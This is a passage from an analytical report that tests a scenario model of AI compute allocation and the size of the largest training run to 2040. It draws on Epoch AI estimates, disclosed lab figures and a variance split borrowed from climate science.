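For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second takes 11 million chip-hours if it achieves 25% of that peak. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Epoch AI assumed that runs achieve 15% to 35% of peak and that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. It accounted for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from such ranges.

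| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material generated by other models), basic research and models that the companies never released. The individual percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Epoch AI estimates cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Even the top of that interval is less than a quarter, so the finding that final runs take a minority of research spending looks solid for these three companies.

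Epoch AI also considered whether companies behind the frontier would spend proportionally more on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't. Three data points are too few to conclude much, but OpenAI's ratio is the most relevant for modeling the largest run.

OpenAI's division of compute spending between research and inference has changed quickly. According to Epoch AI, press reports put its inference compute at $1.8 billion in 2024, about a quarter of the total once the $5 billion for research is included. In 2025, about $8 billion of a $16.3 billion total went to research, according to Epoch AI, so inference had risen to about half. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year. The base case also assumes a shift toward inference, but a far slower one of ten percentage points in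 sixteen years.

These figures don't directly test the base case's 55% for inference, because that 55% is a share of the world's compute, and many chips are used for work that has little to do with frontier models. At Meta, for instance, the systems that choose posts and advertisements probably use about half of the company's AI compute.

There is now also some evidence on how much compute goes to safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, Anthropic proposes to publish three measurements, including compute allocation. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that in a sample week safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the compute used in research that AI carried out. Infobae gives the week as 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic considers the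 figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. It also points out that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models, so a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort.

The model's 1% for safety is a share of the world's compute. If the leading labs together held about 40% to 50% of that compute, and each spent half its portion on research and matched Anthropic's safety share, safety would take 1.2% to 1.5% of the world's total. The 1% default is therefore plausible, though probably on the high side if other labs spend less on safety than Anthropic does.

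Better data may come from audited disclosures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload, sort the logs into categories, publish the totals as often as every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. In their illustrative example, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% sits idle. The totals wouldn't show the size of the largest run, because experiments, data generation and training all fall into the same category.

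### How much of the world's compute the labs use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading labs use, whether they own it or rent it. These are the figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, from the explorer's Epoch AI launch post and its documentation:

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
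| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips × an estimated 46% share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips × an estimated 52% share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar number, 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, the starting point is 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42%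 of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

For Google and Meta, the uncertain part is how much of the company's compute goes to its AI lab. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI had to guess the lab's share of each half, which gave an estimate of 32% to 67% of Google's fleet. Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "pretty rough".

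The five labs' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. This was about 38% of the world's operating stock if chips take one quarter to install and about 51% if they take two. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five labs probably had less than half. The total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's compute by as much as 25%.

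These are shares of all AI compute, while the model's 65% is the labs' share of training compute only. Both figures can be right if other companies mostly run inference. But in the base case for 2025, training at frontier labs takes about 19% of the world's compute. If the frontier labs are these five, they would have had to put 36% to 49% of their compute into training runs, not counting experiments and post-training. At OpenAI, all research and development took only about half of its compute, and if the 2024 pattern held, final runs were a small part of that.

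### Checking the 2024 multiplier

These two kinds of evidence give a rough check on the model's starting point. OpenAI's final runs cost about $0.48 billion, or 7% of its $6.8 billion in compute spending for 2024. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Multiplying the two shares puts its final runs at roughly 0.7% to 1% of the world's operating compute, compared with 3.5% in the base case.

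The spending is from 2024, but the share of world compute is from the end of 2025. Correcting for this widens the gap. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share a year earlier was about two-thirds as large, or 7% to 10%, which lowers the result to 0.5% to 0.7%. This covers all of OpenAI's final runs together, so the largest single run must have been smaller.

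Another caveat favours the model. Epoch AI notes that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so a dollar spent on a final run probably buys more FLOP. If it bought twice as many as a dollar spent on anything else, final runs would be about 13% of OpenAI's FLOP and 0.9% to 1.3% of the world's, still well below 3.5%.

OpenAI may also not have had the largest run of the year. But for any lab with a tenth of the world's compute, a multiplier of 3.5% means putting 35% of its compute for the year into one model. A company that does little else could do that, but it is about five times the share OpenAI used for all its final runs in 2024.

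The base case probably starts several times too high, likely because the model allocates too much compute to training relative to experiments. It allocates 30% of the world's compute to training and 8% to experiments, and assigns 65% of the training compute to frontier labs. Even if those labs ran every experiment in the world, they would use more than twice as much compute on training runs as on experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, spent about one dollar on final training runs for every nine it spent on other research.

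If the true multiplier was 1% or less in 2024, it was already below the base case's value for 2030, and much of the projected decline to 0.42% may come from a starting point that was set too high. The training race scenario, at 3.2% in 2040, would then require a large increase in the share that one run receives, although in the model it is a slight fall from 4%.

### Other published splits

Other forecasts also divide compute between training and everything else, and they disagree widely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, needed such a split to forecast how many models will pass regulatory thresholds. They started from AI 2027's compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, in which training takes 40% of compute through 2026, 30% at the start of 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. They considered the 20% figure an aggressive assumption about AI automating research and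 used 30% for 2028 instead. They also cite GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, in which training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

| Source | Training share | Later training share |
|---|---|---|
| *Allocation Layer*, base case | 30% in 2024 | 18% in 2040 |
| AI 2027 | 40% in 2024 | 20% at the end of 2027 |
| Kumar and Manning | 40% in 2025 | 30% in 2028 |
| GATE | 90% in 2024 | 70% in 2028 |

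Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as training. The 40% in AI 2027 covers pre-training and post-training but not research experiments. A model that only distinguishes training from inference would give training a much higher share. All four sources expect training's share to fall. In the base case of *Allocation Layer*, most of what training loses goes to inference, while in AI 2027 it goes to research. By late 2027 the leading company in that forecast uses about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, 5% to 10% for running AI researchers, and about 20% each for training runs and serving customers. This is close to the version of research acceleration in which compute for the extra experiments comes out of training. The company still uses more than 20 times as much compute for training runs as in 2024.

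Kumar and Manning also have a counterpart to the model's three factors, the largest model share, which is the largest run's fraction of all the compute used to train released models in a year. In their data, this share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020, 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022, and about 10% for the largest run of 2024. The true shares were somewhat lower because the data cover only notable models. For 2025 to 2028, they sample values mostly between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%.

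The equivalent in *Allocation Layer* is the product of the labs' share, concentration and contiguity. In the base case it falls from 11.7% in 2024, close to Kumar and Manning's figure, to 2.3% by 2040. Only the training race scenario, at 9.3%, is still within their range in 2040. Their forecast stops in 2028, so this isn't a contradiction, but the base case assumes more dispersion than appears in their record since 2017.

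The agreement for 2024 also suggests where the base case goes wrong. The three factors look reasonable if "training" means compute spent on released models, but the 30% they are multiplied by looks far too high for that definition. Kumar and Manning's 40%, which they also apply to released models, has the same problem.

### Are the labs' shares rising or falling?

In three of the model's four scenarios, frontier labs hold 50% to 55% of training compute in 2040, down from 65% in the base case for 2024. But by Epoch AI's estimates, the combined share of the world's total compute held by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rose by about half during 2025. Their compute grew from about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 4.5 million a year later, while the world's stock tripled. The 2024 figure is uncertain, particularly for DeepMind, whose interval runs from 214,000 to 775,000.

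In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the AI labs' share of compute to keep growing, at least until they run out of other companies' compute to take over. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, while the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Later figures, in November 2026 entries of Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, are consistent with this expectation. They show compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, while overall compute capacity grows 2.6× a year. Spending and capacity aren't directly comparable, but chips get cheaper per FLOP each year, so the labs' compute is probably growing even faster than their spending.

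Reversing the trend in the labs' share would not change the multiplier very much. If the labs held 80% of training compute in 2040 instead of 55%, the base case would rise from 0.42% to 0.61%. Even at 100%, it would reach only 0.77%.

Concentration matters much more, and the evidence on it is mixed. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI and the French company Mistral, which would spread training compute over more runs. Epoch AI's more recent work describes compute moving towards two companies. A company with more chips can do a larger run, but it may not choose to. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5, while its research compute spending was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributed the smaller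 run partly to market pressure, because scaling up the newer post-training methods would have taken more time, and expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The base case's fourfold fall in concentration would require labs to keep spreading their compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, for most of the period to 2040.

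## Sixteen combinations worked through to 2040

Four supply totals and four allocation multipliers give sixteen possible sizes for the largest training run in a given year. In *AI Economy Timelines*, each of the sixteen paths keeps the same supply and allocation scenarios from 2024 to 2040.

### One combination in full

The base supply scenario has 1.65 × 10³¹ FLOP of usable compute in 2040. The base allocation scenario reduces that to a single run in four steps:

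| Step | Factor | FLOP remaining |
|---|---|---|
| World's usable compute | | 1.65 × 10³¹ |
| Share that goes to training | 18% | 2.97 × 10³⁰ |
| Frontier labs' share of training | 55% | 1.63 × 10³⁰ |
| Concentration in the largest run | 5% | 8.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Contiguity | 85% | 6.9 × 10²⁸ |

That is 50 times the 2024 figure for this combination, or growth of 27.6% a year. According to *Allocation Layer*, the training total in the second row grows about 250-fold over the same period, so four-fifths of the potential growth in the largest run goes to other runs.

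The largest run is small next to the other uses of compute. Inference gets 1.07 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040, about 150 times as much as the largest run. Safety work and evaluation get 1% of the total, more than twice as much as the largest run, whereas in 2024 the largest run was 3.5 times the size of all safety work. The largest run uses 0.42% of the 959 million H100-equivalents in this scenario, which is 4 million chips running all year or 16 million running for three months.

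### The grid for 2040

Repeating the calculation for every pair gives the full grid. All figures are in FLOP, and the multipliers and supply totals are in the headings.

| | Inference-heavy (0.12%) | Base (0.42%) | Research acceleration (0.55%) | Training race (3.24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capex-rich (2.89 × 10³¹)** | 3.47 × 10²⁸ | 1.22 × 10²⁹ | 1.60 × 10²⁹ | 9.38 × 10²⁹ |
| **Base (1.65 × 10³¹)** | 1.98 × 10²⁸ | 6.93 × 10²⁸ | 9.13 × 10²⁸ | 5.34 × 10²⁹ |
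| **Power- or data-centre-constrained (6.64 × 10³⁰)** | 7.97 × 10²⁷ | 2.79 × 10²⁸ | 3.68 × 10²⁸ | 2.15 × 10²⁹ |
| **Chip-constrained (6.54 × 10³⁰)** | 7.84 × 10²⁷ | 2.75 × 10²⁸ | 3.62 × 10²⁸ | 2.12 × 10²⁹ |

The lowest outcome, with scarce chips and heavy inference, is 7.84 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an average growth of 14.1% a year from 2024. The highest, with plentiful money and a training race, is 9.38 × 10²⁹ FLOP, an average growth of 48.1% a year. The base combination is about 9 times the lowest, and the highest is about 13.5 times the base.

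Every cell is its row's supply total times its column's multiplier, so the sixteen results depend on only eight inputs. One row and one column are enough to calculate the rest. For example, multiplying the training race result under base supply (5.34 × 10²⁹) by the chip-constrained result under base allocation (2.75 × 10²⁸) and dividing by the base combination (6.93 × 10²⁸) gives 2.12 × 10²⁹, the figure in the bottom right-hand corner. An error in one input therefore moves a whole row or column. If the chip-constrained total is 20% too low, all four results in that row are also 20% too low, and their agreement with one another is no evidence that any of them is right.

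The training race's lowest result, which occurs with scarce chips, is higher than any result in the other three columns. Those three columns overlap with one another. For example, an inference-heavy world with plentiful money has a larger run than a base-allocation world with scarce chips.

### The spread is about 120-fold

The highest outcome, 9.38 × 10²⁹, is about 120 times the lowest, 7.84 × 10²⁷. The project's documents give a ratio of about 50. That figure first appears in the early notes to *Allocation Layer*, and the finished memo and *Model State* (2026), the project's status page, repeat it.

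Fifty is close to the growth of the base combination between 2024 and 2040, and someone may have confused the two. The early notes also describe the fastest combination as growing "roughly 4×" as fast as the slowest. This seems to come from dividing 48.1% by 14.1%, which gives 3.4 but doesn't show how far apart the final sizes are. Growth of 48.1% multiplies a run by 1.481 each year and growth of 14.1% by 1.141, so the gap widens by a factor of 1.3 a year, or 65 over sixteen years. The two paths also start 1.8 times apart in 2024, so by 2040 they are about 120 times apart (1.8 × 65).

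The error matters to anyone who calculates the range from one end. Fifty times the lowest outcome is 3.9 × 10²⁹, which is below the outcome for the training race with base-case supply.

The spread also follows from the inputs alone:

**spread of the grid = spread of supply totals × spread of multipliers = 4.4 × 27 ≈ 120**

### The path to 2040

The average growth rates hide how much of the growth comes before 2030.

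| Combination | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 | Growth a year to 2030 | Growth a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex-rich, training race | 1.74 × 10²⁷ | 1.53 × 10²⁹ | 9.38 × 10²⁹ | 111% | 20% |
| Base, base | 1.39 × 10²⁷ | 2.39 × 10²⁸ | 6.93 × 10²⁸ | 61% | 11% |
| Chip-constrained, inference-heavy | 9.52 × 10²⁶ | 6.91 × 10²⁷ | 7.84 × 10²⁷ | 39% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the largest run almost stops growing. Usable compute rises 5.6-fold in the 2030s, but the multiplier falls nearly fivefold, from 0.59% to 0.12%, which cancels most of the increase.

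In 2024, the highest result across the sixteen combinations is only 2 times the lowest. By 2030, the results range from 5.6 × 10²⁷ to 1.53 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a 27-fold difference. The lowest 2030 result comes from combining scarce data-centre capacity with heavy inference, although the project recommends scarce chips with heavy inference as the pessimistic floor for every year.

The 2030 figures need a warning, because the disagreement between *Supply Capacity Model* and *Allocation Layer* over the base-case total extends to the other supply scenarios. Dividing the largest runs in the allocation memo by its multipliers recovers the totals it must have used:

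| Supply scenario, 2030 | *Supply Capacity Model* | Implied by *Allocation Layer* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.35 × 10³⁰ | 1.84 × 10³⁰ | +36% |
| Capex-rich | 2.46 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 × 10³⁰ | +46% |
| Chip-constrained | 7.05 × 10²⁹ | 1.17 × 10³⁰ | +66% |
| Power- or data-centre-constrained | 1.04 × 10³⁰ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | −9% |

The memos rank the two constrained scenarios in opposite order for 2030. With the supply memo's totals, the range for 2030 would be 4.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.05 × 10²⁹, and the lowest result would come from scarce chips. The highest result would be 25 times the lowest instead of 27 times, so the choice of memo changes the level of the results much more than their spread. In the bottom row above, the chip-constrained, inference-heavy run would start from 4.2 × 10²⁷ and nearly double in the 2030s instead of staying flat.

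The base case has the same problem in 2025, 2026 and 2027. *Allocation Layer* puts the largest run in 2025 at 4.74 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Interpolating its inputs between 2024 and 2030, as the project does, gives a multiplier of 3.1%, so the run would need 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP of usable compute. The supply memo gives 1.05 × 10²⁹. The gap is over 60% in 2026 and 2027. For 2030 the higher total looked more plausible, because it matches the chip stock at 50% utilisation. For 2027 the lower total is more plausible, because the higher one would require 60% utilisation, more than the 55% the project assumes for 2040. The memos agree on 2024 and 2040, but figures for the years between could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

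### Splitting the spread between supply and allocation

The ranges of 4.4 and 27 already suggest that allocation matters more, but they use only the highest and lowest scenario in each set. A split of the variance uses all of them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It suits quantities that add up, and the largest run is a product, so the calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

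**log(largest run) = log(usable compute) + log(allocation multiplier)**

The grid pairs every supply scenario with every allocation scenario exactly once. The two logarithms are therefore uncorrelated across the sixteen cells, and their variances add up to the total with nothing left over. With base-10 logarithms, where a distance of 1 is a factor of ten, the calculation for 2040 is:

| Scenario | Logarithm | Distance from the set's mean | Squared |
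|---|---|---|---|
| Supply: base | 31.218 | +0.138 | 0.019 |
| Supply: capex-rich | 31.461 | +0.382 | 0.146 |
| Supply: chip-constrained | 30.816 | −0.263 | 0.069 |
| Supply: power- or data-centre-constrained | 30.822 | −0.257 | 0.066 |
| **Supply variance (average)** | | | **0.075** |
| Allocation: base | −2.376 | −0.115 | 0.013 |
| Allocation: inference-heavy | −2.921 | −0.660 | 0.436 |
| Allocation: training race | −1.489 | +0.771 | 0.595 |
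| Allocation: research acceleration | −2.256 | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| **Allocation variance (average)** | | | **0.261** |

The total is 0.336. Allocation accounts for 78% of it and supply for 22%.

*Allocation Layer* reaches the same ranking with different numbers. It puts the allocation scenarios about 0.7 orders of magnitude apart and the supply scenarios about 0.3. The full ranges are 1.43 and 0.65, so the memo's figures are about half of what they should be, though the ratio between them is right. The memo attributes the result to generous supply, reasoning that once compute is ample, the main question is how people use it. This explanation is less convincing, because the split doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Halving all four supply totals would shift every logarithm by the same amount and leave the variances, the spread and the 78% unchanged.

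The split depends on how far apart the project placed the scenarios in each set. Nearly all the allocation variance comes from two scenarios, the training race and the inference-heavy case. Without the training race, allocation's share would fall from 78% to 53%, and the spread from 120 to about 20. Widening the supply set would also reduce allocation's share. If the supply totals were twice as far apart on the logarithmic scale, their range would be about 20-fold, and supply would account for 54% of the variance and allocation for 46%. *Supply Capacity Model* cites a range of that width, Epoch AI's 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for 2030.

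Even a scenario that changes almost nothing affects the split. Research acceleration sits at the mean of the allocation set, so it adds nothing to the squared distances but still counts in the average. Without it, allocation's share would rise from 78% to 82%. The 78% correctly describes these eight inputs, but quoting it as a finding about the AI industry would be a mistake.

### Why the allocation range is wider

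A supply scenario takes the lowest of four ceilings, so raising one input soon runs into another limit. An allocation scenario multiplies four inputs, so their effects compound. The project also moved all four allocation inputs in the same direction, and for 2040 the training race has the highest value of every input while the inference-heavy scenario has the lowest or joint-lowest.

In a product, every input has the same leverage. Raising any of them by 10% raises the largest run by 10%. One input can matter more than another only because its values cover a wider range:

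| Input, 2040 | Lowest | Highest | Range | Part of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 3% | 15% | 5× | 38% |
| Training's share | 10% | 35% | 3.5× | 29% |
| Usable compute | 6.54 × 10³⁰ | 2.89 × 10³¹ | 4.4× | 22% |
| Frontier labs' share | 50% | 65% | 1.3× | 6% |
| Contiguity | 80% | 95% | 1.2× | 4% |

The last column counts each input's own variation plus half of any extra variation that comes from moving together with another input. Training's share ranks above usable compute, despite its narrower range, because it rises and falls with the rest of the allocation scenario. The table also corrects *Allocation Layer*, which ranks the labs' share second among the unsourced inputs. On the memo's own values for 2040, training's share matters almost five times as much as the labs' share.

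Concentration, a single unsourced percentage, widens the grid more than usable compute, which combines all the assumptions about chips, electricity, buildings and money. Knowing the 2040 value of concentration would cut the spread from 120 to 24 if the other inputs kept their ranges. Knowing usable compute instead would cut it to 27.

Changing only concentration in the base combination gives these results for 2040:

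| Concentration | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | Growth a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (inference-heavy value) | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 24% |
| 5% (base value) | 6.9 × 10²⁸ | 28% |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 33% |
| 15% (training-race value) | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 37% |
| 20% (base value for 2024) | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 39% |

If the labs kept concentration at its 2024 level, the base run would grow 200-fold instead of 50-fold. That would make it larger than the training-race runs in either constrained-supply scenario.

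It is hard to say which row is realistic, partly because concentration is the share of all frontier training compute that belongs to the lab with the largest run, multiplied by the fraction of that share the lab puts into the run. A lab with 30% of frontier training compute that puts half of it into one model gives a concentration of 15%. A lab with 15% that puts in a fifth gives 3%. The closest measurements are Epoch AI's figures for three developers, whose final runs took 10% to 23% of their research compute spending. These figures don't settle the matter, because each covers only one company, counts experiments in the denominator and adds together all the models the company released in the period.

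The early notes to *Allocation Layer* suggest that a concentration of 20% to 25% would shrink the gap between the training race and the historical growth trend by about one order of magnitude. The training race already assumes 15%, so this change would multiply its results by only 1.3 to 1.7. Even in the base combination, raising concentration from 5% to 25% would increase the results only fivefold.

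### The same method in climate science

Climate researchers have split ranges of projections in this way since 2009, and their experience helps in judging the 78%. The usual reference is Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, which *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) still describes as a seminal contribution. Hawkins and Sutton took 15 global climate models and ran their analysis on each model's temperature predictions under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, 45 predictions in all. They separated three sources of uncertainty:

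- Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate. They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and measured the scatter around it.
- Model uncertainty is disagreement between models given the same emissions. They measured the variance across models within each emissions scenario and averaged it over the three.
- Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. They averaged the models within each emissions scenario and measured the variance of the three averages.

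They assumed that the sources don't interact, so they added the three variances to get the total. At regional scale, model uncertainty and internal variability dominated for the next few decades, and emissions made very little difference for about 30 years. By the ninth decade, emissions were the largest source of uncertainty over much of the globe.

The compute grid has the same layout, with supply scenarios in place of climate models and allocation scenarios in place of emissions. It has no counterpart to internal variability, because every path is a smooth curve. A real record of largest runs would have some scatter, since GPT-5, for instance, used less compute than GPT-4.5.

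Hawkins and Sutton worked with temperatures, not their logarithms. If the grid is likewise kept in plain FLOP, moving from base allocation to the training race adds 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP under base supply and 8.2 × 10²⁹ under capex-rich supply, so the effect of allocation depends on supply. The 2009 method has no separate term for this interaction, so it is included in the variance of whichever set of scenarios takes the place of the climate models. Allocation accounts for 59% of the variance if that set is supply, and 83% if it is allocation.

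*A simple, coherent framework for partitioning uncertainty in climate predictions* (Yip, Ferro and colleagues, 2011) uses analysis of variance, a standard statistical method that gives the interaction between factors its own term. Applied to the grid in plain FLOP, the method assigns about 59% of the variance to allocation, 17% to supply and 23% to their interaction. Taking logarithms removes the interaction, because the training race multiplies the base-allocation result by 7.7 at every supply level. It also keeps the capex-rich training race from dominating. In plain FLOP, that one cell accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

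The climate results also depended on the data used. After the statistician Northrop repeated the analysis on all 97,200 possible subsets with two runs per model and scenario, Yip and colleagues agreed in their *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"* that the results were sensitive to the dataset. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020) compared two generations of climate models and found that the newer one often had more model uncertainty, in absolute terms and as a share of the total. Hawkins and Sutton noted that their scenario estimate rested on only three emissions scenarios. The compute grid rests on four scenarios of each kind, all from one project.

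Climate scientists also check their models against observations. Hawkins and Sutton gave less weight to models whose simulated warming by 2000 was above or below the observed 0.25°C. The project instead gives all its scenarios equal weight.

Hawkins and Sutton split the uncertainty to find out where research could narrow it. Better science could reduce model uncertainty at every time horizon, but not scenario uncertainty, which depends on future emissions. In the compute grid, concentration involves both kinds. Disclosures by the labs could pin down its value today, which would narrow the 2024 starting point. Like future emissions, its value in 2040 depends on decisions that companies haven't made yet, so better data on the present would narrow it much less.

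### How the ranking changes with the question

Allocation dominates only for the largest run. The same eight scenarios also give results for other quantities in 2040, and the same split of logarithms applies to each:

| Quantity in 2040 | Spread | Due to supply | Due to allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's usable compute | 4.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Compute for inference | 7.7 | 91% | 9% |
| Compute for research experiments | 15 | 68% | 32% |
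| All training compute | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| Frontier labs' training compute | 20 | 58% | 42% |
| Largest training run | 120 | 22% | 78% |
| Largest run as a share of the world's compute | 27 | 0% | 100% |

Someone estimating electricity demand can ignore the allocation scenarios, because they don't change the number of chips. Someone estimating the compute available to serve users can nearly ignore them too. Supply causes more of the variation even in the frontier labs' total training compute. Allocation causes more only at the last step, when the model uses the concentration input to divide that total among individual runs.

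Climate projections change in a similar way as the quantity being projected gets narrower. Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability made up a larger part of the uncertainty for the British Isles than for the global average.

For the largest run, allocation's share of the variance also varies by year. It is 83% in 2024, 66% in 2030 (71% with the supply memo's totals) and 78% in 2040. The 2024 figure means little because the whole grid is only twofold wide that year. The highest supply total is 3.8 times the lowest in 2030 and only 4.4 times in 2040, while the range of multipliers grows from 7 to 27.

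Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found the same dependence on the question in a model with different inputs. It varied one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest and recorded the change in the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. At first, that number was highly sensitive to how many models are close in size to the largest run. By 2030 this input hardly mattered, because the largest runs would be so far above 10²⁶ FLOP that most models over the threshold would be much smaller than them. A higher threshold would keep the input important for longer.

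Chip efficiency and the length of training runs hardly affected the count. Epoch AI attributed this to their narrower ranges, 3-fold to 10-fold, compared with about 300-fold for investment in 2030. Its conservative and aggressive investment scenarios, $30 billion and $1 trillion, are only 33-fold apart, but that is still several times wider than the range for either of the other two factors.

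## How the sixteen figures compare with the record and with other forecasts

*AI Economy Timelines* starts in 2024, so three of its seventeen years are over or nearly over. Readers can compare its figures for those years with what companies built and trained. It helps to check the largest training run and the world's total compute separately, because a good estimate of one can obscure an error in the other.

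### The largest runs of 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025, so the record consists of estimates and a few disclosures and gets sparser towards the present.

All sixteen combinations start between 8.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.74 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2024, with the base combination at 1.39 × 10²⁷. *Allocation Layer* notes in its own list of uncertainties that recent frontier models cluster between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The base figure is 14 to 140 times as high as the values in that range.

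OpenAI's spending provides a second check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% of an H100's peak speed, that money buys about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ across Epoch AI's ranges for price and efficiency. The base combination's single run is 3.5 to 16 times as large as all of OpenAI's final runs that year combined. This check uses the same spending data as the earlier check on shares, so it isn't independent evidence, but it measures the overshoot in FLOP.

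The largest known run of 2025 is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The base combination has 4.74 × 10²⁷ for that year, more than nine times as much.

The newest evidence is Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026. It gives the history of Claude's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text before any later training, in reply to the same curve that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published for his company in November. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest 2026 run on the grid's pessimistic path, with scarce chips and heavy inference, is 4.14 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 40 times that level. The largest run in the base combination is over 90 times that level.

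However, Kaplan's statement is about most Claude models, while the grid is about the largest run of any company. A few Claude models could be much bigger than his figure, and so could models that Anthropic trained but has not released. The figure does cover the whole of training, including post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that is linked in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

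In the same thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov reads the wording as consistent with a larger compute budget for Anthropic's top models, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov also guesses that a pretraining run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, Anthropic will reach the grid's 2024 starting level in 2027.

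Other labs may be using more compute, and the largest run of 2026 may well belong to a company that has disclosed nothing. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

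The hardware for such a run exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would take 81 days to complete the pessimistic path's 2026 run and about six months to complete the base combination's. Either run would be at least eight times larger than Grok 4's training run, and there is no public sign of one that large.

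Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much machine computation a civilisation's energy could support, puts frontier runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶, an order-of-magnitude estimate. Together, the figures look like this, in FLOP:

| Year | Scarce chips, heavy inference | Base | Capex-rich, training race | Record or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | At most 4 × 10²⁶ for all of OpenAI's final runs |
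| 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
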